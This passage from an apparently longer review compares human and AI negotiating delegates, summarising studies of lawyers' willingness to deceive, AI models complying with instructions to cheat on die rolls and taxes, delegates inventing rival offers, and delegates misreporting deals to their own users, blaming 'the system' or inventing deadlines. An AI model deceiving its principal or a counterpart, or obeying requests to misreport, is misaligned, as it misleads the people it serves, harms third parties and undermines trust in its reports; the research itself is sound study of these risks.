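The second row covers the 592 lawyers who got the milder request. Overall, 30 per cent agreed to one request or the other, and only half refused both. A client who approached three such lawyers in turn would have about a two-in-three chance of finding one who was willing (1 − 0.7³).

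Many of the lawyers who agreed seem to have thought they were doing the right thing. On a scale from 1 to 10, those who agreed to the first request rated client confidentiality as a reason at 9.63, attorney-client privilege at 9.60, and their role as a zealous advocate at only 3.75. Hinshaw and Alberts explain that confidentiality doesn't excuse helping with a fraud, but 26 per cent of all the lawyers did not think that staying silent here was a misrepresentation. Some may have misunderstood the rule, and others may have preferred the reading that let them please the client. Sixty-seven per cent also wrongly thought the girlfriend's wish to settle was a material fact, a mistake that gained them nothing.

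Men and women gave similar answers to the first request, but men did better on the second. Hinshaw and Alberts warn against concluding that male lawyers are more ethical, because the survey used only one scenario and other research tends to find the opposite or no difference. The answers are also hypothetical. Lawyers might be more willing to agree when a real client pays their fees and can leave, or less willing because real deception can end their careers.

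### Does representing others encourage deception?

An experiment published in 2020 compared people who represented a team with people who negotiated for themselves, a comparison the survey lacked. Its 173 participants imagined that a company had invited them to pitch an advertising campaign, and that they would have to persuade a rival with the same idea to change it. Those who represented a team were more willing to use tactics such as false promises, averaging 3.54 on a scale of willingness, compared with 3.03 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small, accounting for about 4 per cent of the variation.

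The researchers expected representatives to show more moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards don't apply or that someone else is responsible. In this experiment, representatives scored about the same as the other participants.

Constituents' opinions had a much larger effect. In a second experiment, 171 students prepared to negotiate for a group of four, and most read a message from each constituent about whether deception was acceptable. These students' willingness to use unethical tactics averaged 2.50 when no constituent approved of deception, 2.86 when one did, 4.38 when three did and 4.50 when all four did. Students who read no messages averaged 3.67.

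These results differ from the research on toughness in two ways. A hawkish minority can make a representative competitive, but a minority that approved of deception had no more than its proportional influence. Representatives without instructions usually bargain much like those told to compete, but here they fell in the middle. People may assume that constituents want a tough negotiator without assuming that they also want one who lies.

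Constituents can still encourage lies without meaning to. Later experiments in the same series found that representatives made more unethical choices when constituents merely endorsed competitive bargaining than when they endorsed ethical conduct. Moral disengagement helped explain this result. Most of these experiments measured what people said they would do, but one measured the tactics they actually used in a negotiation.

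### Profiting without lying yourself

Delegation can weaken a principal's restraint as well as the agent's, because she no longer has to do anything dishonest herself. A seller who would be ashamed to invent a rival buyer can tell her agent to do whatever it takes and never ask what he said. The titles of two articles by economists, *Avoiding Lying* (Erat, 2013) and *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012), describe the attraction.

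*Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested whether people cheat more when they can leave the details to a machine. In the first study, 597 Americans saw ten die rolls on a screen and earned one cent for each point they reported. Everyone saw the same rolls, which were worth 35 cents if reported honestly and 60 cents if reported as all sixes.

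Some people reported the rolls themselves. Others had a simple program do it, and the way they instructed it made a large difference:

| How people made their reports | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

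People who wrote rules had to spell out the lie, for instance by telling the program to report a 2 as a 6, while people who turned a dial towards profit never had to say how to make it. The researchers counted anyone who chose less than full accuracy as dishonest, which may exaggerate the effect of the dial, but the main findings also held when they compared the numbers reported. In a second study, 801 people could choose whether to delegate. About half did, and the results were almost the same.

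An instruction such as "get me the best price you can" is closer to the dial than to the rules. The principal doesn't ask for a lie, but the delegate may tell one while pursuing the goal. Köbis and colleagues mention a real case in which a tool for writing product reviews turned users' vague guidance into specific false claims, and its seller faced sanctions.

### People and machines with the same instructions

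In their third study, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language, once for a human agent and once for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the participants who wrote them. The researchers found no clear evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to.

The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI. The human agents could earn up to 50 cents by reporting what the principal wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money. The researchers didn't tell either kind of agent whether the writer had meant the instructions for a person or a machine, and they gave each some of both. People and the model nearly always obeyed instructions to be honest. When told to cheat fully by reporting every roll as a six, the model usually complied, but people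 often didn't.

Three other models behaved much like GPT-4. In a later test on 55 requests for full cheating, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied 98 per cent of the time, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied 79 per cent of the time.

A fourth study used taxes. People earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then had to declare their income and pay 35 per cent of it to the Red Cross. Cheating therefore took money from a charity. This time 695 principals wrote instructions and 869 people acted as agents. Principals intended machines to declare slightly less of their income than humans, 82.9 per cent compared with 85.0 per cent. The approximate rates of compliance with requests for full cheating, which here meant declaring no income at all, were:

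| | Human agents | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Die rolls | 40% | 95% |
| Taxes | 25% | 60% |

In the tax result, the models were as likely as people to be completely honest, but they rarely compromised. When principals wanted to declare nothing, 35 per cent of human agents declared everything anyway, as did the models in 35 per cent of cases. Another 39 per cent of people declared part of the income, compared with 4 per cent of the models' reports. Many people seem to have been willing to cheat a little for a stranger, but not as much as he asked.

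Köbis and colleagues also tested three warnings. A general one said that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, a specific one said that misreporting was dishonest, and a prohibition said that the model was not permitted to misreport under any circumstances. They placed each warning either in the system prompt (the background instructions written by whoever deploys the model) or at the end of the principal's message.

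In the die-roll task, GPT-4 became mostly honest with any of the six combinations. The three newer models kept cheating in most cases unless the prohibition appeared at the end of the principal's message. In that position, the prohibition reduced the odds of cheating across the four models by about 99 per cent, which would take a model from cheating 95 times in 100 to about 13. In the tax task, the same prohibition reduced the odds by about 94 per cent. The other warnings also worked fairly well in that task when they followed the principal's message, except with Llama. The specific warning had no clear effect there when it was in the system prompt.

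The warning works best in the principal's own message, which is also the least practical place for it. A principal who wants her delegate to lie won't add a prohibition, so the provider would have to insert one. The provider would also have to foresee the lie, because a ban on the specific misreport worked better than the general reminder.

In all of these tasks, the agents filled in a report rather than negotiating, so they had no counterpart who could ask questions, become suspicious or lie in return. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and current ones may refuse more often. The results are still the most direct comparison of human and machine agents given the same dishonest instructions, and they give little reason to expect an AI delegate to refuse to lie just because a person might.

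### Lies nobody requested

AI delegates may also lie without being told to. Köbis and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which a language model turned to insider trading while pursuing profit. In a negotiation, a model may pretend to have a better alternative, such as a rival buyer.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) looked for such inventions in negotiations over a house with an asking price of $240,000. The buyer could pay up to $235,000 and the seller would accept as little as $225,000. Each of four OpenAI models negotiated against a copy of itself 100 times, and the researchers compared these conversations with those of people bargaining over the same house. The model o4-mini invented an alternative 7 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for GPT-4.1-nano and 3 per cent for people.

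These differences are too small to show that models lie more than people. Another language model labelled the tactics, and its labels agreed only moderately with human judgements. Each model was also told it was the buyer or the seller, so the experiment doesn't show how a model behaves when it represents someone else.

Shah and colleagues noticed that models invented alternatives more often when the prompt left out details of the house and recent nearby sale prices. A model that has to argue for a price with few facts may make some up. If so, giving a delegate the seller's survey, the builder's invoices and a list of recent sales could make it more honest as well as more persuasive.

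Although the models lied about alternatives, o4-mini and GPT-4.1-nano often disobeyed their instructions as sellers by revealing their lowest acceptable price early. A delegate could therefore invent a rival buyer and tell the couple the seller's true limit in the same conversation. A lawyer who follows Rule 4.1 would conceal the limit without inventing a buyer.

### Conscience or fear of punishment

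Human agents may refuse to lie because it would trouble their conscience or because they might be punished. Those in the die-roll task had little to fear, since they were strangers recruited online and nobody threatened to punish them for cheating. Refusing also lost them money. Some may have wanted to look honest to the researchers, but conscience is the most likely explanation for most of those who refused.

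Lawyers have more to lose by lying. Those who refused the client's first request rated the importance of their integrity at 9.65 out of 10 on average, the risk of breaking professional rules at 9.54, and the likelihood that the truth would come out in a lawsuit at 7.02. These ratings can't separate conscience from fear of a penalty, because people may overstate their integrity when explaining their own good behaviour, and a lawyer can respect a rule without fearing punishment. In the survey of 215 lawyers that Carnegie Mellon University summarises, those with higher scores for moral character were more willing to negotiate honestly and less likely to think of negotiation as a game, which gives some independent support for conscience. A better test would give lawyers the same request and vary only the chance that anyone would discover the lie.

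If conscience is the main thing that keeps human representatives from lying, developers have to train an equivalent into an AI delegate. The four models in the *Nature* study had some of it, since all of them complied less in the tax task than in the die-roll task, perhaps because tax evasion is a more familiar wrong than misreporting a die roll. That is a reason to worry about negotiation, where bluffing is normal and must be common in a model's training text. A developer would have to teach the model to keep quiet about the seller's limit but not to invent a buyer.

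Software could help check verifiable claims. A platform could hold back any message that mentions a rival offer until it finds the offer in the seller's records. Misleading silence would be much harder to catch. To detect that a roof leak had been concealed, for example, the software would need evidence that the buyers believed the roof was sound, that the seller had told them so, and that a builder had since found the leak.

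If people are honest mainly because they fear punishment, the penalty for a delegate's lie has to fall on the principal or the provider. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to a machine may leave more evidence than delegating to a person. If a seller's delegate invented a rival offer, the record would show the lie, but it would also show that she wrote only "get me the best price you can". She could blame the delegate, and its provider could reply that it had never told the model to lie. Holding her responsible for her delegate's false claims regardless of her instructions would remove the advantage of giving vague ones, although it would be harsh on a seller who didn't know the delegate might lie.

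Even a well-trained delegate protects the couple only if the seller keeps using it. In another study by Köbis and colleagues, people chose between agents after seeing how each had reported earlier die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents and were more likely to pick a completely dishonest one when it was a machine. A seller can also replace a delegate that refuses to lie far more easily than a client can replace a lawyer.

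## Whether language models behave like human representatives

Köbis and colleagues gave people and language models the same dishonest instructions and found that the models complied more often. Researchers have seldom compared the two so directly in negotiation. Many studies, like Ali's voting games, test only models.

### What a fair test compares

Suppose an estate agent's asking price for a house is $312,000 when the seller is away and $316,000 when she is in the room, while a language model's is $318,000 in both cases. The model is the tougher negotiator, but only the agent's price changes when the seller is watching. To find out whether models react to being watched as people do, a researcher has to compare how much the price changes for each.

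The game and the principal's wishes must also stay the same. If a prompt says that the seller is reading every message and wants the highest possible price, either piece of information could cause a higher demand.

In such a test, the model may change its behavior as people do, not change it, or change it in the same way for a different reason. For example, a model might hold out longer with the seller present because it imitates how human agents act in front of their clients, or because she keeps giving it good advice. The price could be the same in both cases, but only the imitating model would still hold out longer if she said nothing.

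Liang and Xu think the central question is whether models advance their principals' interests, not whether they bargain like people. That is the better standard for a company choosing a delegate. But their theoretical benchmark can't predict how a delegate will react when the principal joins the talks. Research on human representatives might, if models react as people do.

### Negotiating with and without a user

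Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, came closest to a fair test. They ran the same seven negotiations with and without a "user", their word for the principal. Without a user, the delegate was given its principal's wishes in its prompt and could close a deal alone. With one, it had to ask about those wishes in a private conversation, could consult the user at any turn, and needed the user's consent to the final terms. The user couldn't see the messages between the two delegates. Only one side had a user, played by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and the two delegates ran on the same model as each other.

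In four of the games, the two sides bargained mainly over the price of a widget, a car, a bicycle or an engineer's time. In another, they split $100, with counteroffers allowed. In the remaining two, they divided items that they valued differently, such as camping supplies. In the main comparison, each of eight models played each of the seven games 100 times with a user and 100 times without one, for a total of 11,200 runs.

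The side with a user earned more, by an average of 13.7 per cent of the highest average payout in each game. In the $100 game, the gain was 25.9 per cent. If the two sides would otherwise have split the money evenly, the side with a user got about $67 and the other got $33.

The gains ranged from 35.8 per cent for the widget to roughly zero in the two games with items to divide, partly because of how the games were scored. The engineer would accept $100 an hour and the manager would pay at most $105, so a single dollar changed the payout a lot, and the gain was 19.2 per cent. In the car sale, the seller's payout was the entire price, so a few hundred dollars changed it very little, and the gain was 1.4 per cent. The overall average is therefore a poor predictor of what a user would add in any particular negotiation.

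Delegates with a user also bargained more firmly. Their opening offers were 0.30 standard deviations more aggressive on average, although the difference varied between games. Their concessions were 0.37 standard deviations smaller, with the campers' game as the only exception. Their concessions were smaller partly because they made 5.0 offers on average instead of 2.9. A delegate that comes down from $320,000 to $310,000 concedes $5,000 per offer if it makes two further offers, but $2,500 per offer if it makes four.

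They also presented flexible wishes as fixed limits in 17.4 per cent of runs, compared with 2.9 per cent without a user. One user described her goal as "a strong target, not a hard minimum", but her delegate told the other side it was "non-negotiable". This tactic was almost unrelated to payouts (a correlation of .08), while aggressive opening offers had a correlation of .39 with payouts.

### Misreports and invented deadlines

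Pan and colleagues also looked for misconduct, counting false reports, invented urgency and promises about things outside the negotiation, but not tactics that might be legitimate, such as exaggerating a limit. Misconduct towards the counterpart appeared in 2.6 per cent of runs without a user and 5.5 per cent of runs with one. Misconduct towards the user appeared in 14.3 per cent of runs with a user, but this figure has no baseline because the other runs had no user to mislead.

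Most of the misconduct towards users involved misreporting. One user told her delegate to offer $42 and to accept the other side's $43 only if the other side refused $42. The delegate accepted $43 immediately, then told her that the other side had "held firm". Another delegate promised its user both hats and a ball, although the counterpart had offered only the hats. Its written reasoning shows that it noticed the mistake before asking for her approval, but it blamed "the system" for presenting different terms. She rejected the deal. A third delegate said it would finalise a deal unless its user objected within two minutes, although the game had no such time limit.

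The models differed enormously:

| Model | Payout change with a user | Misconduct towards user | Towards counterpart, no user | Towards counterpart, with user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +19.0% | 50.0% | 3.4% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | +1.7% | 16.3% | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +16.7% | 5.1% | 0.4% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +13.3% | 3.4% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | +9.6% | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.4% |
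| Qwen3.6 Plus | +16.6% | 15.9% | 2.8% | 6.6% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | +15.3% | 15.9% | 2.9% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | +17.6% | 6.1% | 4.1% | 5.1% |

Without Haiku, the average rate of misconduct towards users would be 9.2 per cent instead of 14.3. Sonnet's payout gain was too small to distinguish from chance, and Terra's misconduct towards counterparts didn't rise. A claim about how "language models" treat their users would therefore be misleading without the name of the model.

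Misconduct didn't get these delegates better deals either, since its correlation with payouts was close to zero for every type.

### What the user contributed

Two further conditions help explain the results. In the first, a passive user copied out the principal's wishes at the start and answered every later question with "I'll leave it to you". In the second, an opening-only user discussed strategy before the talks and then became passive.

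| User | Payout change | Misconduct towards user | Misconduct towards counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (baseline) | (not possible) | 2.6% |
| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Active only at the start | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Active throughout | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

The passive user brought no extra money, so the gain seems to have come from what active users said. In one campers' game, the user told her delegate what to demand first, which items to give up and what to keep secret. Such strategic advice from a second model would help explain why the gain was smaller when Terra advised a copy of itself than when it advised most of the others.

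Misconduct depended much less on advice. With a passive user, misconduct towards users was still 60 per cent of its level with an active one.

The comparison between having a user and having none has two confounds. Delegates with a user had to ask for wishes that the other delegates found in their prompts, and they also had to get the user's consent. Pan and colleagues tested both confounds with four of the models, on games where an active user raised payouts by 24.0 per cent. Neither explains the gain, which was 24.2 per cent when the wishes were also in the prompt and 22.5 per cent when the consent step was removed.

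However, removing the consent step cut misconduct towards users from 13.4 to 4.3 per cent. A delegate asking for approval has to describe the deal, and it can get the description wrong. An approval rule that relies on the delegate's summary therefore protects a principal less than it appears to. In the case of the missing ball, the user could refuse because the software showed her the actual terms next to the delegate's account of them.

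### How far to trust the numbers

Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged the misconduct. One of the researchers had labelled 229 turns from 20 runs by hand, and Sol scored 0.84 out of 1 against these labels when judging whole runs. The score combines the share of real cases a judge catches with the share of its accusations that are right. That is good agreement, but even rare false alarms matter when misconduct is rare. If Sol wrongly accused 1 in 100 innocent runs, those errors would make up more than a third of the 2.6 per cent rate. Longer conversations also give a judge more to misread. The two GPT models had the lowest rates of misconduct towards users, and Sol is also a GPT model, so the analysis is worth repeating with a judge from another company.

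The users were simulated too. The main results held in two games when Sol or Claude Sonnet 5 played the user instead of Terra, but all three are patient, articulate models that answer at once. A real seller might be vague, change her mind or ignore the delegate until the next day. *Choose Your Agent* involved real people, but it studied how they used different kinds of AI help, not how a delegate's behavior changes when its principal is present.

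A higher payout for one side also doesn't necessarily mean a better deal overall. Two sides splitting $100 can't both gain from having a user, whereas both sides in the campers' game can, though they may miss the chance. In one run, the first camper valued food at 4 points a package, water at 3 and firewood at 5. The second valued food at 3, water at 4 and firewood at 5. They agreed on a deal worth 21 points to the first and 16 to the second, and the first camper's user called it "a strong bundle". If the first camper had swapped his one package of water for the second's one package of food, both would have gained a point.

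### People with an audience, models with a user

Human negotiators usually yield less when constituents watch them, and delegates with a user made smaller concessions. The sizes are roughly comparable. With groups of equal size, a difference of d standard deviations converts to a correlation of

r = d / √(d² + 4)

A d of 0.37 converts to a correlation of about .18, which equals the weakest of the five human results in Druckman's average for visibility. The comparison is loose because Druckman measured how far people moved in total, not the size of each step. Runs of the same model may also vary less than people do, which would make a given difference look larger in standard deviations.

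In the 1979 experiment by Carnevale and colleagues, observed negotiators committed themselves to fixed positions more often. Similarly, delegates with a user more often called a flexible wish non-negotiable. The observed negotiators also made more threats. Among the models, invented urgency towards counterparts rose from 0.2 to 0.9 per cent of runs, but this measure leaves out threats that a delegate could have carried out, so we don't know whether threats in general increased.

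The human negotiators in 1979 did worse for their own side when observed, while the delegates did better for theirs with a user. The difference may be due to the games. The delegates' gains came from games about a price or a sum of money, where stubbornness can help, and they made no significant gains in the two games where trading mattered most.

A bigger difference is that people react even to an audience that gives them no advice. Johnson's observers only called out the moves, yet his students reacted to threats very differently depending on who was calling them out. A passive user didn't raise the delegates' payouts, which is the best evidence so far that a principal's presence alone doesn't make a model a tougher negotiator. It isn't conclusive, because Pan and colleagues reported payouts and misconduct for the passive user but not opening offers or concessions. A principal who says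 "I'll leave it to you" may also make a human agent relax.

Users in this experiment didn't normally see the bargaining, but in an additional test they could read the delegates' messages to each other. The payout gain was 22.2 per cent, about the same as without this access, and misconduct towards users didn't fall (13.9 per cent compared with 13.4). A human agent who knew his client could read the offers would presumably be more careful about telling her that the other side had held firm.

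Instructions also seem to affect models and human representatives differently. Benton and Druckman's representatives bargained competitively even when nobody had told them to. Even with the information that a better price meant a higher payout, AI delegates without a user bargained less firmly than those whose users discussed strategy with them. These models may not have assumed that a principal wants tough bargaining, or they may have assumed it but lacked a strategy for it.

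The union negotiators that Walton and McKersie describe are a closer human parallel for the misreports. They exaggerated what they had won so that members would accept the deal. The models also misreported most when they needed approval. But the negotiators exaggerated to protect their jobs, a motive the models did not have.

### Similar compromises, different steps

In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026) found a clear case of models behaving like people, but for a different reason. They compared 764 people with 800 agents, all running on Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from 2024. Each participant chose among nine numbered locations in a simulated landscape, where higher numbers meant larger rewards but a greater risk of capture by a predator. Participants made 120 choices alone and then 60 with a partner. In the paired rounds, the midpoint of the two choices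 determined what both received.

Cautious and bold partners moved towards each other among both people and agents. The bold partner moved further among people, an average of 0.54 locations compared with 0.34 for the cautious one, while among agents the cautious partner moved 0.67 and the bold one 0.36. Some of this movement may be a statistical artefact, since a participant labelled "cautious" after a run of unusually low choices would tend to choose higher numbers later anyway.

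People and agents also converged differently. For every location that separated them from their partner, people moved about 0.37 locations closer on the next trial, while the agents moved only 0.08. People also responded to their partner's previous move, but the agents showed no detectable response.

This difference could matter in a negotiation even if average prices were similar to those humans negotiate. A seller might tell her delegate to make an early concession in the hope of getting one back. That is often sensible with human buyers, but if the buyers use a delegate that doesn't reciprocate, she would give up money and get nothing in return.

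Participants also divided the credit or blame after each trial. On a scale from 0 to 1, people claimed 0.081 more of the credit for successes than of the blame for failures. The agents had a smaller bias of 0.031 and chose an even split 74 per cent of the time. People who gave their partner's preferences more weight were less biased in their own favour, but this link disappeared in the agents once Okada and colleagues controlled for the distance between partners. They warn against relying on agents' self-reports, which would include a delegate's explanation to its principal of why talks failed.

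The experiment is good evidence that behaviour can differ even when averages are similar, but it provides little evidence about representation, because nobody in it had a principal or exchanged offers. It also tested only one model, whose attitudes to risk came from descriptions in the prompt.

### Debates under observation

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) tested whether a model writes differently when its prompt mentions an observer. They ran 100 debates on whether artificial intelligence is conscious, each between four copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2. They measured vocabulary variety by dividing the number of different words by the total number of words, and also measured how much it grew between the first and last rounds.

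| What the prompt said | Growth in variety |
|---|---|
| University researchers are observing and evaluating | 24.9% |
| Unnamed observers are evaluating | 24.2% |
| An automated AI system is evaluating | 22.2% |
| Nobody is observing | 20.6% |
| Researchers are the audience, but nobody is monitoring | 17.7% |

The title overstates what these figures show. Debates observed by researchers differed from unobserved ones by 4.3 percentage points, which wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Only the highest and lowest figures differed significantly. The drop when an AI system replaced human observers was even smaller. Messages for the researchers' audience were about 3 per cent longer than the others, which is a clearer result but a very small effect.

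A second run of four of the conditions gave almost identical averages, and three of the four matched to the first decimal place. The closeness of the match makes it less reassuring, because two independent runs should have differed by more. With 20 debates per condition, each average had a standard error of between 1.2 and 1.8 points.

At most, the study shows that describing the audience can slightly change one model's style. A wider vocabulary doesn't show that a model would bargain harder, and the agents had no principal to please. A model debating AI consciousness may also be unusually sensitive to being told that researchers are evaluating how it represents its own nature.

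### Imitation, approval or confusion

There are three possible explanations for why a delegate's behaviour changes when it has a user. One is that the delegate may be imitating how human agents in its training text behave in front of clients. This fits the fixed positions, but not the finding that having a passive user didn't raise payouts. It also doesn't easily explain why a delegate would misstate the counterpart's last offer to the counterpart, as one did when it described a $200 rise as $1,000.

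Another explanation is that training on people's ratings teaches models to please users. Pan and colleagues cite earlier research in which assistants agreed with users at the expense of the truth, and did so more when they could see past conversations with the user. A model trained this way might falsely tell a user that her instructions had worked, or make a deal sound better than it was. Delegates made fewer misreports without the consent step, which fits this explanation. But some delegates pressed reluctant users to accept, which a tendency to please users doesn't easily explain. Training can also reward finishing tasks, and this may have influenced those delegates more than rewards for user approval did.

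A third possibility is that the delegates get confused. A delegate with a user has to follow two conversations and remember more offers, so it has more chances to mix them up. Pan and colleagues also cite evidence that models lose track in long conversations. Confusion is consistent with the many factual mistakes and with the fact that they brought no benefit. It would also explain why Li and Shi's delegates refused their own principals less often when each message carried its sender's name.

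Delegates with a user were 2.9 percentage points more likely than those without one to commit misconduct towards the counterpart, and 2.0 points more likely after the researchers adjusted for the number of negotiating turns. Longer talks therefore explain about a third of the gap. The total amount of text could explain more, because a single turn can include a long private exchange with the user, which this adjustment misses.

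Each account may explain a different result. Advice from a second model probably explains most of the extra money. Confusion seems the most likely source of the mistakes in messages to counterparts. A wish for approval or completion may add to the misreports when a deal needs consent. There is little evidence so far that imitation of human representatives caused any of these results, but no experiment has really been designed to look for it.

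### An experiment to separate them

A better experiment could use the house sale. Every delegate would get the same notes, including the seller's $300,000 minimum and the delay to her new flat, and face the same scripted buyers. These buyers would concede by a fixed rule and reveal their preferred moving date only if asked. The experimenter could then compare delegates on price, joint outcome and honesty, knowing that the buyers followed the same rules each time.

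Some delegates would negotiate alone. Others would have to send regular updates to an automatic log, and the rest would send the same updates to the seller. Both the log and the seller would reply only "Received", so the log would add a second conversation without adding a person. If delegates made as many mistakes when reporting to the log as when reporting to the seller, confusion from handling two conversations would be enough to explain the mistakes. If they bargained more firmly only when reporting to the seller, her presence would matter even without advice.

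Two more changes would help to separate the accounts. The experimenter could label every message with its sender, and could compare versions of an open model from before and after training on people's ratings. The predictions are:

| Change | Imitation | Training to please | Confusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent seller instead of log | Firmer bargaining | Rosier reports | No difference |
| Sender's name on each message | No difference | No difference | Fewer mistakes |
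| Training on people's ratings | Little difference | Rosier reports | Little difference |

The comparison between versions would be the hardest to interpret, because this training can also make a model better at following a conversation. The experimenter should therefore count flattering and unflattering mistakes separately. Confusion should produce both kinds, whereas a model trained to please should mostly make mistakes that flatter the seller.

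Researchers could test imitation further by writing in half the notes that the seller admires hard bargaining and in the other half that she prefers a fair deal. If a silent seller made delegates tougher in the first case and gentler in the second, they would be responding to her much as accountable people do. If she made them tougher in both cases, they would be copying a cruder stereotype of an agent with a client.

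People should also play the delegate, with the same notes, buyers and replies. The seller's rating could determine the pay of some and have no effect on the pay of others. If only those whose pay depended on the rating became tougher in front of the seller, that would suggest they were responding to their own stake. If both groups became tougher, the cause could be a learned norm that models share.

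The sample size needed depends on the effect. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in misconduct from 2.6 to 5.5 per cent, the experimenter would need about 720 negotiations in each condition. Running that many is cheap with models but expensive with people. Detecting a rise in fixed positions from 2.9 to 17.4 per cent would take only about 65 per condition, and detecting an effect as large as Druckman's average for visibility would take just under 50. The part of the experiment with people could therefore concentrate on firmness and leave rare kinds of misconduct to a larger study.
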